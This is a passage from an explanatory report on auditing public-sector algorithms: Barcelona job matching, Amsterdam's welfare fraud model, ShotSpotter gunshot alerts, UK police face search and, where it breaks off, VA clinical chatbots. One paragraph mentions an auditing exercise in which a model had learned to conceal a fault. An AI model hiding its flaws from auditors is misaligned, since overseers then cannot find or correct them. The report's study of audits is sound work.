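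Some of the other findings are weaker. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, but the records contain only 285 such pairings, perhaps from far fewer people. The agency forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' pairings to employers. At that rate, one or two of the 285 would have reached an employer, so the fact that none did is weak evidence of bias. The records also contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

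Galdón-Clavell could not tell what caused the gaps. The records did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% did not give the candidate's gender. Nobody had recorded the analysts' keywords. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency did not record who used those filters or which candidates a search had left out. It also did not systematically collect employers' decisions, so even the reassuring hiring figures may be incomplete.

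Training data would have filled few of these gaps. TalentClue's matching may not even learn from examples; it may just look for exact words. It was up to the agency to collect most of the missing information. If analysts had saved their searches, an auditor could have repeated each one without the age and sex filters and seen which candidates appeared. The auditor would have needed access to the platform, but no knowledge of how the vendor built it.

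The records did show that the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates roughly halved for everyone over the same years, from about 18% to 9%, but a proportional fall would have left a gap of more than three points. Galdón-Clavell could not say whether the process had become fairer or the mix of candidates and jobs had changed, and concludes that agencies need to measure continuously. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a firm that carries out such audits and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures support it because an audit of 2022 alone would have missed the earlier, larger gap.

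### Amsterdam had the data and was still wrong

Amsterdam's own staff developed Smart Check, so the city did not have to go through a vendor to get the data. The model scored each welfare application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those above 0.56 for a closer look. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

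These examples were unlike the applications the model would later score. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, found that more than half of the examples were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The labels came from caseworkers' judgements, so any bias in those judgements could pass into the model.

The city tested the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

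A different measure would have given the opposite result, with the Dutch faring worse. Among the people the model flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch did not need investigating. The city preferred its own measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then corrected the bias by reweighting the training data, which only someone who holds the data can do. Normally, each past case counts equally in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, the city gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western one. For cases that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a suspect application. When the city tested the new version on the earlier applications, the difference by nationality had almost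 disappeared.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and its biases were the reverse of the first version's. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than the old process, though it was meant to send fewer, and its flags were about as likely to be right as a caseworker's. The city announced the end of the pilot that November.

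Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women, a 22% difference. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The city had also fitted the correction's weights to bias it measured a year or more earlier. If the 2023 applicants were different, those weights could have overcorrected.

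The excess of flags is easier to explain. More than half of the training examples were suspect, and a model trained on such data tends to flag too many applications. The city could have predicted this from its training data, and Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the threshold would have fixed it. Knowledge of the training data was useful here, as it was to the FEMA officials who expected errors in new regions, but neither agency made full use of it.

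Amsterdam's experience is also good evidence for testing a tool on live cases before relying on it. The city had promised to monitor the pilot closely in *Researchworthiness*, its public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register. It did so, and ended the pilot after a few months. Accounts differ on how well the city could compare the model with the old screening. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare their bias. The city then returned to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

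Journalists later found a fault that the city had missed. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, explains that privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists used these to fill in the four cells of the error table for each group. They found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that the correction for nationality had made this worse. The city had never checked whether applicants had children. This arrangement depends on trusting the agency to run the tests properly, and Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

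### Whether an agency needs the training data

An agency can find out how often a tool is wrong, and for whom, without the training data. The researchers in Ontario and the journalists in Amsterdam did this with the tool's output, the true outcomes and the groups people belonged to. Galdón-Clavell found unequal shortlisting in Barcelona records that did not even show which candidates were suitable. The output alone is not enough for either kind of check, because it shows neither the true outcomes nor who belongs to which group.

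The exercise by Marks and colleagues is the best evidence that auditors need the training data, but it concerned a fault that the model had learned to conceal. A fraud score can't conceal its errors in a comparable way from an agency that checks enough cases. The exercise is more relevant to chatbots, which can behave well on thousands of ordinary questions and badly on a kind nobody thought to ask. Even for chatbots, one team's failure is not enough to show that auditors must have the training data.

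An agency that has the training data can still fail to predict how a tool will behave in use. With Smart Check, the city had the data, the model and a test on real applications, and it still got both the number of flags and the direction of the bias wrong. Even if the difference between men and women in the pilot was partly luck, the model flagged too many people and was no more accurate than the staff it was meant to improve on.

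Training data matters more for explaining and repairing a fault than for finding one. Amsterdam could reweight its training examples, while the Ontario researchers could only move students on and off a list. Neither approach worked well, so the comparison does not show that an agency with the data will succeed in repairing a fault. But an agency without the data has to ask the vendor to retrain the model, and will need evidence of the fault to support its request.

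The training data can also shorten the search. In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit requests, the tool wrongly flagged many of the 600 self-employed applicants. A random check of 500 decisions would include about 30 of these applicants, only about ten of them flagged. An agency that knew to look at self-employed applicants could check all 200 of their flagged cases. A short description of whom the training data covered would be enough to tell the agency where to look, and a vendor could write one without handing over anyone's records.

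## Gunshot detection in New York and Chicago

Police departments that use ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts officers to the location, have difficulty recognising whether most of the alerts they receive are errors. Officers arrive, find nothing, and often cannot tell whether somebody fired a gun and left or a firework went off. The vendor, which changed its name from ShotSpotter to SoundThinking in 2023, has sold the system to New York and Chicago, and auditors in both cities have examined the outcomes of the alerts.

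### How a sound becomes a police alert

The vendor installs acoustic sensors, including more than 2,000 in New York. When several sensors pick up a bang, software compares when the sound reached each one. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a sensor that picks it up half a second after another is about 170 metres farther from the source. The time difference between two sensors narrows the source to a curve on the map, and further sensors narrow it to a point. The software also uses the angle at which the sound arrived, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021).

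An algorithm then judges whether the sound resembles a gunshot. One of the vendor's employees listens to the recording, checks the waveform and the number of sensors that detected the sound, and confirms or overrules the software. Reviewers dismiss most sounds. The whole process took 43 seconds on average in June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. Because a person makes the final judgement, a reviewer who becomes less strict has the same effect as a lower threshold for alerts.

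The police receive a location, the number of shots, and a note if there seem to be several shooters or an automatic weapon. They do not receive alerts for sounds the vendor dismissed, and the vendor does not tell the New York City Police Department (NYPD) exactly where its sensors are. Privacy is part of the reason. In 2019 the Policing Project at New York University's law school found a small risk that the sensors could pick up people's voices. It recommended that the company store less audio, keep sensor locations to itself and refuse requests for recordings, and the company says it has done so. These limits protect residents but make it harder for anyone outside the company to check the dismissed sounds for gunfire.

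### A standard that counted only misses

When the NYPD renewed its contract in 2021, it added a performance standard. The vendor has to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers and locate it to within 25 metres, leaving aside silenced guns and the smallest calibres. The two sides calculate a score for each borough every month:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings the sensors missed + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

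If a borough's score is below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the city gets a credit worth two weeks' fees for that borough. The three-year renewal cost about $22 million, so two weeks' fees for the whole city would be about $280,000.

Both errors in the formula are misses. A false alarm raises the score, because the formula counts every alert as real gunfire. In February 2022 the vendor sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed or dismissed 30 shootings, so it scored 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts, all for fireworks, it would have scored 270 out of 300, or 90%.

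The standard did help the NYPD detect missed shootings, the error it was written to catch. Manhattan scored below 90% in eight months of 2022, and the police deducted credits for two quarters. The vendor blamed noise and dense building in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors there. The police could find this weakness using reports from 911 callers and patrols of shootings that had produced no alert, without knowing where the sensors were or what recordings the vendor had used to develop its software.

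The auditors used the NYPD's tracking records to look for false alerts. The police count an alert as a confirmed shooting if they find evidence such as a gun, bullet casings or video, or if there is a victim, an eyewitness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. The New York City Comptroller published figures for eight months.

| Month | Alerts | Confirmed shootings | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
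| July 2022 | 788 | 161 | 20% |
| September 2022 | 993 | 169 | 17% |
| January 2023 | 1,115 | 129 | 12% |
| February 2023 | 1,074 | 99 | 9% |
| March 2023 | 1,239 | 104 | 8% |
| April 2023 | 1,127 | 144 | 13% |
| May 2023 | 1,041 | 127 | 12% |
| June 2023 | 940 | 122 | 13% |
| Total | 8,317 | 1,055 | 13% |

From January to June 2023, the vendor scored above 90% in all five boroughs, but police confirmed no more than 13% of its alerts in any of those months. The vendor could also score this high while missing many known shootings. With 940 alerts in June, it could have missed 104 shootings and still scored 90%. It would then have alerted police to 122 of 226 known shootings, a recall of 54%. The auditors do not report how many it missed that month.

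The auditors chose July 2022 because it had the lowest contract score of that financial year, but it also had the highest share of confirmed alerts. The share fell as the scores improved in 2023. This would be expected if reviewers had begun approving alerts for more doubtful sounds, which raises the score. But the auditors did not examine the reviewers' decisions, and eight months not chosen at random are weak evidence of a trend. The season may also matter, since fewer people are outdoors in winter to witness a shooting.

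### What an unconfirmed alert means

Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded (firecrackers, for example), and left 771 as unconfirmed because they found no evidence either way. The system's precision could therefore have been anywhere from 13%, if none of the 771 were real gunfire, to 95%, if all of them were.

Real gunfire can easily leave nothing to find, because a shooter may fire from a car, pick up the casings, or use a revolver, which does not eject them. The NYPD told the auditors that some alerts are probably confirmed later in an investigation, but it does not record these confirmations and could not say how many there were. It could narrow the range inexpensively by updating the original record after a later confirmation, or by searching a random sample of scenes more thoroughly.

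ShotSpotter's critics and its vendor have both claimed more than the records can support. In a 2024 press statement, *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System*, New York City Comptroller Brad Lander correctly said that 87% of alerts did not turn out to be confirmed shootings, but he then complained about officers "chasing down car backfires and construction noise". Nobody knows what most of those sounds were. The vendor, SoundThinking, makes the opposite mistake in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*. It argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, which would mean the system could hardly ever be wrong.

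The number of misses is uncertain too, because a missed shooting is counted only if the police learn of it some other way. A study by Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn, cited by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, found that 911 calls reporting gunfire fell by about 30% after St. Louis installed ShotSpotter. If New Yorkers also stopped calling because they assumed the sensors would pick up the shots, the police would learn of fewer misses, and the vendor's score would rise even if the sensors were no better.

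### What Chicago's records showed

Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018 without holding its own competition, relying instead on a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had already awarded. Similar shortcuts limited the terms some federal agencies could get. In December 2020, Chicago extended its contract to August 2023. The Inspector General's report on what the alerts had produced came out eight months after the extension.

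The report covers 50,176 alerts that officers responded to between January 2020 and May 2021, of which 8,346 had no recorded outcome. Of the remaining 41,830, officers recorded a likely gun crime in 4,556, or 10.9%. (The report's summary gives 9.1%, which is the share of all 50,176 alerts.) About 70% of the recorded outcomes had the code "other police service", which gives almost no information about what officers found. The analysts also kept alerts that dispatchers had marked as duplicates, which may lower the percentage if several alerts came from one shooting.

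Chicago's result is close to New York's 13%, but it is based on the type of crime that officers recorded, while New York's counts any evidence of a shooting, including a 911 call. The similarity is good evidence that officers in both cities usually found nothing, but it does not show that the systems had similar false alarm rates.

The Inspector General also looked for harm that neither city's alert figures could measure. Police records linked 1,056 alerts to stops of 1,740 people, and officers recovered a gun after 152 of those alerts. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert by number. Analysts read 72 of these, and in ten of them officers had cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for a stop or search. In one case, officers found no weapon when they patted down a man who had sworn at them and had something heavy in his pocket. They cited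 the many alerts nearby as one reason for the search.

False alarms can therefore do harm long after officers have left the scene. A neighbourhood with many of them looks more dangerous than it is, and police may treat its residents with more suspicion. New York's standard does not account for this harm.

The Inspector General made no recommendations and did not settle on a cause for the low figures, but said that if missing or unmatched records explained them, the department's record-keeping was preventing a proper evaluation. This caution is fair, and it applies equally to claims made by the system's supporters and its critics.

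### How the police and the vendor replied

Chicago's police said the system let them reach victims, find witnesses and collect evidence faster than if they relied on 911 calls, Government Technology reported. SoundThinking claimed 97% accuracy, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). If that means 97% of alerts are correct, almost all the Chicago alerts that turned up no evidence must have been real gunfire. After the New York audit, the company told Smart Cities Dive that the auditors had focused on the wrong metrics.

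Speed is the best argument for the system, and New York's auditors found a modest gain. In June 2023, officers arrived 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire. The NYPD objected that this comparison leaves out the time people take to call. It does, but it also leaves out the 43 seconds the vendor takes to send an alert. The system would have the five-minute advantage the vendor advertises only if callers waited about four minutes on average.

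The other benefit is that police learn of shootings nobody reports. SoundThinking says more than 80% of gunfire may go unreported. A 2016 study published by the Brookings Institution found that residents of Washington, DC, called 911 about only 12.4% of shootings, but it counted the shootings with ShotSpotter data, so any false alarms would make reporting look rarer than it was. In New York, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June, or 27%, had no 911 call. The true share is probably higher, because 911 calls are among the evidence that gets alerts confirmed.

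Even so, learning of 33 shootings a month that the police might never have heard about is a substantial benefit. But officers also spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm, or twice that if they went in pairs. The NYPD pointed out that these officers were already on patrol, so the city did not call anyone in on overtime. It also argued that their presence deters crime, though it conceded that this is hard to measure. Two studies cited in the Chicago report give little support for a large effect. Mares and Blackburn found no significant fall in crime in St. Louis, and a study of 68 large metropolitan counties found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

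The auditors asked the NYPD to develop a standard that took unconfirmed alerts into account. The department replied that it was open to one but that the auditors had not proposed any. This complaint was reasonable, because a good standard is hard to write. If the vendor's fee depended on the share of alerts confirmed, the fee would depend partly on how hard officers searched. The vendor could also raise that share by withholding doubtful alerts, some of which would be real shootings. Counting both false alerts and missed shootings would at least show whether the vendor was reducing one by increasing the other.

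The department's objection to publication is weaker. It said people unfamiliar with the data might misinterpret the figures, but it could have published the three groups separately and explained what "unconfirmed" means.

### New York renewed and Chicago stopped

The auditors had advised the NYPD not to renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation. The department said it had no time for one, although it had about six months. In February 2025 Lander's office sent the renewal back for reasons unrelated to the audit. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that the documents added an optional fourth year, which city rules did not allow, and that the office can review contracts only for procedure.

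Thirteen days later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million, which runs to December 2027. The company said it still had to meet a 90% "accuracy rate" and had averaged 94% in 2024. If these figures come from the contract's formula, they do not measure how often an alert was right. Lander had complained that month that the contract still gave the vendor no incentive to reduce false alarms. New York therefore appears to have renewed without adopting the auditors' main measure.

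Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, ended the city's use of ShotSpotter in 2024 and promised a replacement. He has since said that violence fell and police responded faster in every neighbourhood that used to have the sensors. The claim about response times came from Robert Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, who compared the six months before and after the switch-off. His comparison did not include responses to gunfire, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026). Vargas told the city council that a single before-and-after comparison "cannot carry that weight", though the predicted disaster had not happened.

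The homicide figures have the same limitation. Homicides fell by about 32% in 2025 in the neighbourhoods that had lost their sensors, and by about 29% across the city, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Because the two falls are so similar, most of the improvement probably had nothing to do with ShotSpotter. The figures are good evidence against a large rise in killings after the switch-off, but they can't show whether the system had saved a smaller number of lives.

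Nine companies, including SoundThinking, have bid to supply the replacement. In October 2026 Sharla Roberts, the city's chief procurement officer, announced a trial in six police districts to check vendors' claims independently under real conditions. WTTW News reported that the trial would begin within two weeks, but CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city is changing its plan. By mid-November the trial had no start date and might not begin until early 2027, according to Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026). The trial may also include software that looks for visible guns in camera footage.

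In a November referendum, more than 72% of Chicago voters backed bringing gunshot detection back, Focal News reports. *Gunshot detection tech’s future on Chicago ballots as Johnson pushes pilot* (Reed, 2026) explains that the vote was only advisory. On 18 November the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026). Unless the trial starts sooner than expected, Roberts will have to choose a system before the city has tested any of them, or tell the council why it should wait.

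## Facial recognition in the UK Police National Database

In September 2024, British police chiefs responded to an independent test of their face-matching software by raising the threshold, the score a match must reach. They reversed the change a month later because it left forces with far fewer potential suspects.

Police forces share intelligence through the Police National Database. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, bought the database's image search software from Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the database holds about 19 million custody images (photographs of people police have detained), and officers search them around 25,000 times a month.

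### Scores and thresholds

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. The software compares the face with those in the gallery, here the custody images, and gives each pair a similarity score. It then lists the best-scoring candidates above the threshold. A trained operator checks the list and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting.

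If the person in the probe is in the gallery but not on the list, the search has missed them. If the person is not in the gallery, anyone on the list is a false alarm. Two pictures of the same person usually score higher than pictures of two different people, but a blurred picture of the right person can score lower than a sharp picture of a lookalike. Raising the threshold therefore removes lookalikes but also some correct matches.

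The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The resulting report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), gives the two error rates at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Person not in the gallery: searches with a false alarm | Person in the gallery: searches that missed them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 0.5% |
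| 0.80 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 8.1% |

One threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups. If the software tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group, more of those pairs will pass the threshold, causing more false matches for that group. Separate thresholds could in principle even out the rates, but officers would have to guess an unknown person's race and sex from a photograph and justify treating the groups differently.

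### What the laboratory found

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, including selfies and other pictures taken on phones and cameras, indoors and outdoors. For the gallery, it used about 180,000 real custody images, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's custody-style photograph in the gallery and 3,914 without it.

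With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so it was almost perfectly accurate for every group. The differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Group | False alarms at 0.85 | False alarms at 0.80 | False alarms at 0.75 | True matches found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 96.9% |
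| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-alarm rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. At 0.85, these differences were not statistically significant. At 0.90, there were no false alarms, but the software found only 87% of the Black volunteers, compared with 91% of the white volunteers and 98% of the Asian volunteers.

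Some of these rates are imprecise. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and their true rate at 0.80 could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. The rate for white people probably reflects a single false match. The test is good evidence that Black women face many more false alarms than white women, but the hundredfold ratio between their rates could easily be wrong.

A false alarm affects the person in the gallery who resembles the probe, usually someone from the same group as the person in the probe. The laboratory therefore estimated who would wrongly appear at the top of the list if police searched for each group in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian people would make up about 31% of these wrong candidates but account for about 8% of the arrests in the laboratory's figures. Black people would make up 25% of the wrong candidates and account for 10% of arrests. The laboratory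 points out that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the software's bias.

The real gallery is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, so each search has more chances of turning up a lookalike, and false alarms at any given threshold are probably more common in practice. But the gap in false alarms between groups may be narrower, because if the real gallery resembles the arrest figures, most of the people in it are white men, and a search for a white man would run through far more faces like his than it did in the test.

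For these results the laboratory needed photographs of people whose identity it knew, not Cognitec's training data.

Neither the Home Office nor police chiefs will disclose the threshold that police forces use. The Home Office says that at that threshold the software finds over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds below 0.85, where the gaps between groups are large. The Home Office's statement that the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances" is therefore too mild, because those circumstances seem to include ordinary use.

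### The higher threshold and its reversal

The Home Office had some warning before the laboratory's test. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the ministry upgraded the software in 2021 and ran its own tests the next year. Those tests showed seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and varying performance across racial groups. The ministry commissioned the independent test in winter 2023.

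Police chiefs learned of the results in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and in October the council reversed the decision. Wilding and Boffey found this in council documents, in which the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had reduced bias and harmed operations.

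Few people outside the Home Office and the police were in a position to object. The UK had no biometrics commissioner, who independently oversees such technology, for almost a year until November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In spring 2025, when the bias was not yet public, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the tool and to search for a suspect's image before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

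The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias in late November 2025, about 14 months after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The public learned on 4 December, when the Home Office published the test. Its summary mentioned reissued training and a replacement algorithm but left out that police had raised the threshold and then lowered it. Wilding and Boffey revealed the threshold changes the following week.

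The association of elected police and crime commissioners, the APCC, was also critical, saying that police had put the technology into use "without adequate safeguards in place". The commissioners acknowledged that police had since introduced some mitigations.

### The lost leads

Finding a suspect quickly can prevent further crimes. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about fourteen days without face search and typically minutes with it. The same force used it on footage from a bus and elsewhere to arrest a man within 48 hours of an attack on a woman. These examples compare having face search with not having it. They do not bear on the 2024 dispute over the threshold, because a search at a higher threshold is just as fast.

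Whether the higher threshold hurt police searches depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. Out of every 1,000 searches, 560 returned a potential match at the old setting and 140 at the higher one. In the laboratory, raising the threshold all the way from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of true matches. If police photographs behaved the same way, the old setting could have found the right person in at most 152 searches, even if all 140 matches at the higher setting were correct. The change would therefore have lost at most about a dozen correct identifications, while removing at least 408 lists that contained only the wrong people.

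However, police photographs are usually worse than the volunteers' pictures, which were in focus and showed the whole face. A dark still from a security camera may give the right person a low score, and a higher threshold would then remove a useful lead. The forces could be right that they lost many true matches, but their figures of 56% and 14% do not establish this because they count potential matches without showing which were correct.

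The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* covers 3,813 searches of the database by Police Scotland in 2023–24, before the threshold changed. The searches produced 57 matches or leads, a rate of 1.5%. If other forces had a similar success rate, most of their potential matches led nowhere. But Computer Weekly reports that Police Scotland had not audited its searches or assessed their performance, so it may have failed to record some successes.

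Forces could have settled much of this by taking a few hundred old cases in which other evidence had confirmed the suspect's identity, rerunning the searches at both thresholds, and counting the suspects who appeared at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. They could also have tried thresholds in between, since 0.85 removed most of the false alarms in the laboratory tests while losing few true matches.

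### Wrongful suspicion and the officer's check

Critics feared that police would investigate innocent people because they resembled someone else. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if police accept its biases. Wilding and Boffey count more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024 and suggest that the software could have misidentified thousands of suspects.

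The database's facial recognition search has almost certainly listed thousands of wrong people. If 56% of 25,000 monthly searches return a list, that is about 14,000 lists a month. If only one in ten of those lists did not include the person police were looking for, that would still be 1,400 a month. People who appear on a list do not necessarily become suspects, and nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a wrong match. By November 2025 forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches. Police detained Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, for half an hour after street cameras wrongly identified him, so his case is not evidence about the database.

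Some of the people at risk are in the database only because police have kept their custody images unlawfully. Fraser Sampson, then biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in 2023 that there were "probably several million" such images, according to Computer Weekly.

The Home Office relies on checks by officers to protect people from false matches. Two people must look at a match, and police are supposed to treat it as intelligence that needs supporting evidence. This should catch many errors, since a lookalike may be too tall or may have been in prison on the day of the crime. But the laboratory did not test the officers, so there is no measure of how often they catch wrong matches. Their task is also harder than telling two random people apart, because the software has already picked out the faces most like the probe image.

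Having officers check matches would bring fewer innocent people under suspicion, but even a good check would leave the racial disparity in place. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for Black women and 10,000 for white women, none of whom are in the gallery. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.80, about 990 of the searches for Black women and 10 of those for white women would produce a false alarm. If officers rejected 95% of these false alarms regardless of race, about 50 would remain for Black women and perhaps one for white women.

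The police inspectorate has since found that officers do not always make the check properly. Its November 2026 report found that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Some made too few further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred probe images and pictures containing several faces, and the laboratory's results are a poor guide to accuracy on such images.

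Inspectors also found patchy records, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. This makes the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring, because if officers do not record that a search led them to someone, nobody may later connect a mistaken arrest with the software. According to the same article, inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Officers therefore had more than 215,000 lists to check that year. The share in 2024 was 56%, though matches may have been counted differently.

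### The replacement and the reviews of 2026

The Home Office responded to the technical problem by buying different software from a vendor called Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs. The Idemia software scores matches on a different scale, and at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 it found every true match and raised no false alarms for any group. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7,727, for example, it found the true match for 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

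This is a clear improvement, since the old software had no setting that avoided both kinds of error. But a perfect score suggests that the photographs were too easy to show where the new software starts to fail. With a gallery a hundred times larger and dark or blurred probe images, the range of safe thresholds will probably shrink and may disappear. Police forces could then have to choose between useful leads and equal treatment, as they did in 2024.

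The Home Office planned to try the new software in operation early in 2026. It is not clear whether forces now use it for their searches, and in November the inspectors still described the algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the ministry promised to monitor how well and how fairly the service works. The police may still change the national settings as a matter of "operational policy", so a reversal like the one in 2024 could happen again.

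The ICO also audited several forces' use of facial recognition, including retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police, according to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that in August the ICO published lessons from five forces, which had fully or partly accepted all 107 of its recommendations. The lessons included checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias. Some of the audits covered live cameras, so the 107 recommendations are not a count of problems with the national database.

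The inspectors found no comprehensive law governing the technology, which left forces unsure of their legal basis for using it. A week earlier, the government had announced plans to legislate in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The government plans to create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. This body could challenge a decision to lower a threshold only if police or the Home Office had to report the decision and the test results behind it.

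## Chatbots in US veterans' hospitals

Clinicians in US veterans' hospitals use chatbots to draft notes about their patients, but the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) does not know how often they do this or which notes a chatbot helped to write. British police had test results for their face-matching software, but VA does not routinely evaluate what its chatbots produce in clinical work and is unlikely to learn of a mistake that harms a patient.

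The evidence comes from VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), a watchdog within the department. In January 2026, its inspectors warned of a risk to patients in a short memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. VHA is the Veterans Health Administration, the branch that runs the hospitals. They published their full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, minutes and internal messages. They did not check patients' records for errors, so their work is good evidence of how VA oversees the chatbots but can't show how often the chatbots cause harm.

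### How clinicians use the chatbots

VA allows staff to enter patient information into two general-purpose chatbots: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in text, such as the transcript of a visit, and adds a prompt, or instruction. The chatbot returns a draft that the clinician can copy into the patient's record or use when deciding on treatment. Neither chatbot could search the web at the time of the review, so answers to general medical questions could be out of date. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

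Two employees had made an app for sharing prompts, and the inspectors sorted the 135 prompts they found there. They judged 79 to be clinical, of which 56 were for drafting notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and 6 for other purposes. Staff were therefore using the chatbots for clinical work openly, sharing their prompts on a site run by VA's own AI team. According to MeriTalk, VA's public inventory of its AI tools describes VA GPT as helping with administrative tasks. The count doesn't show that most chatbot use is clinical, because staff chose which prompts to share and may have used one prompt once and another thousands of times.

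### Three gaps in monitoring

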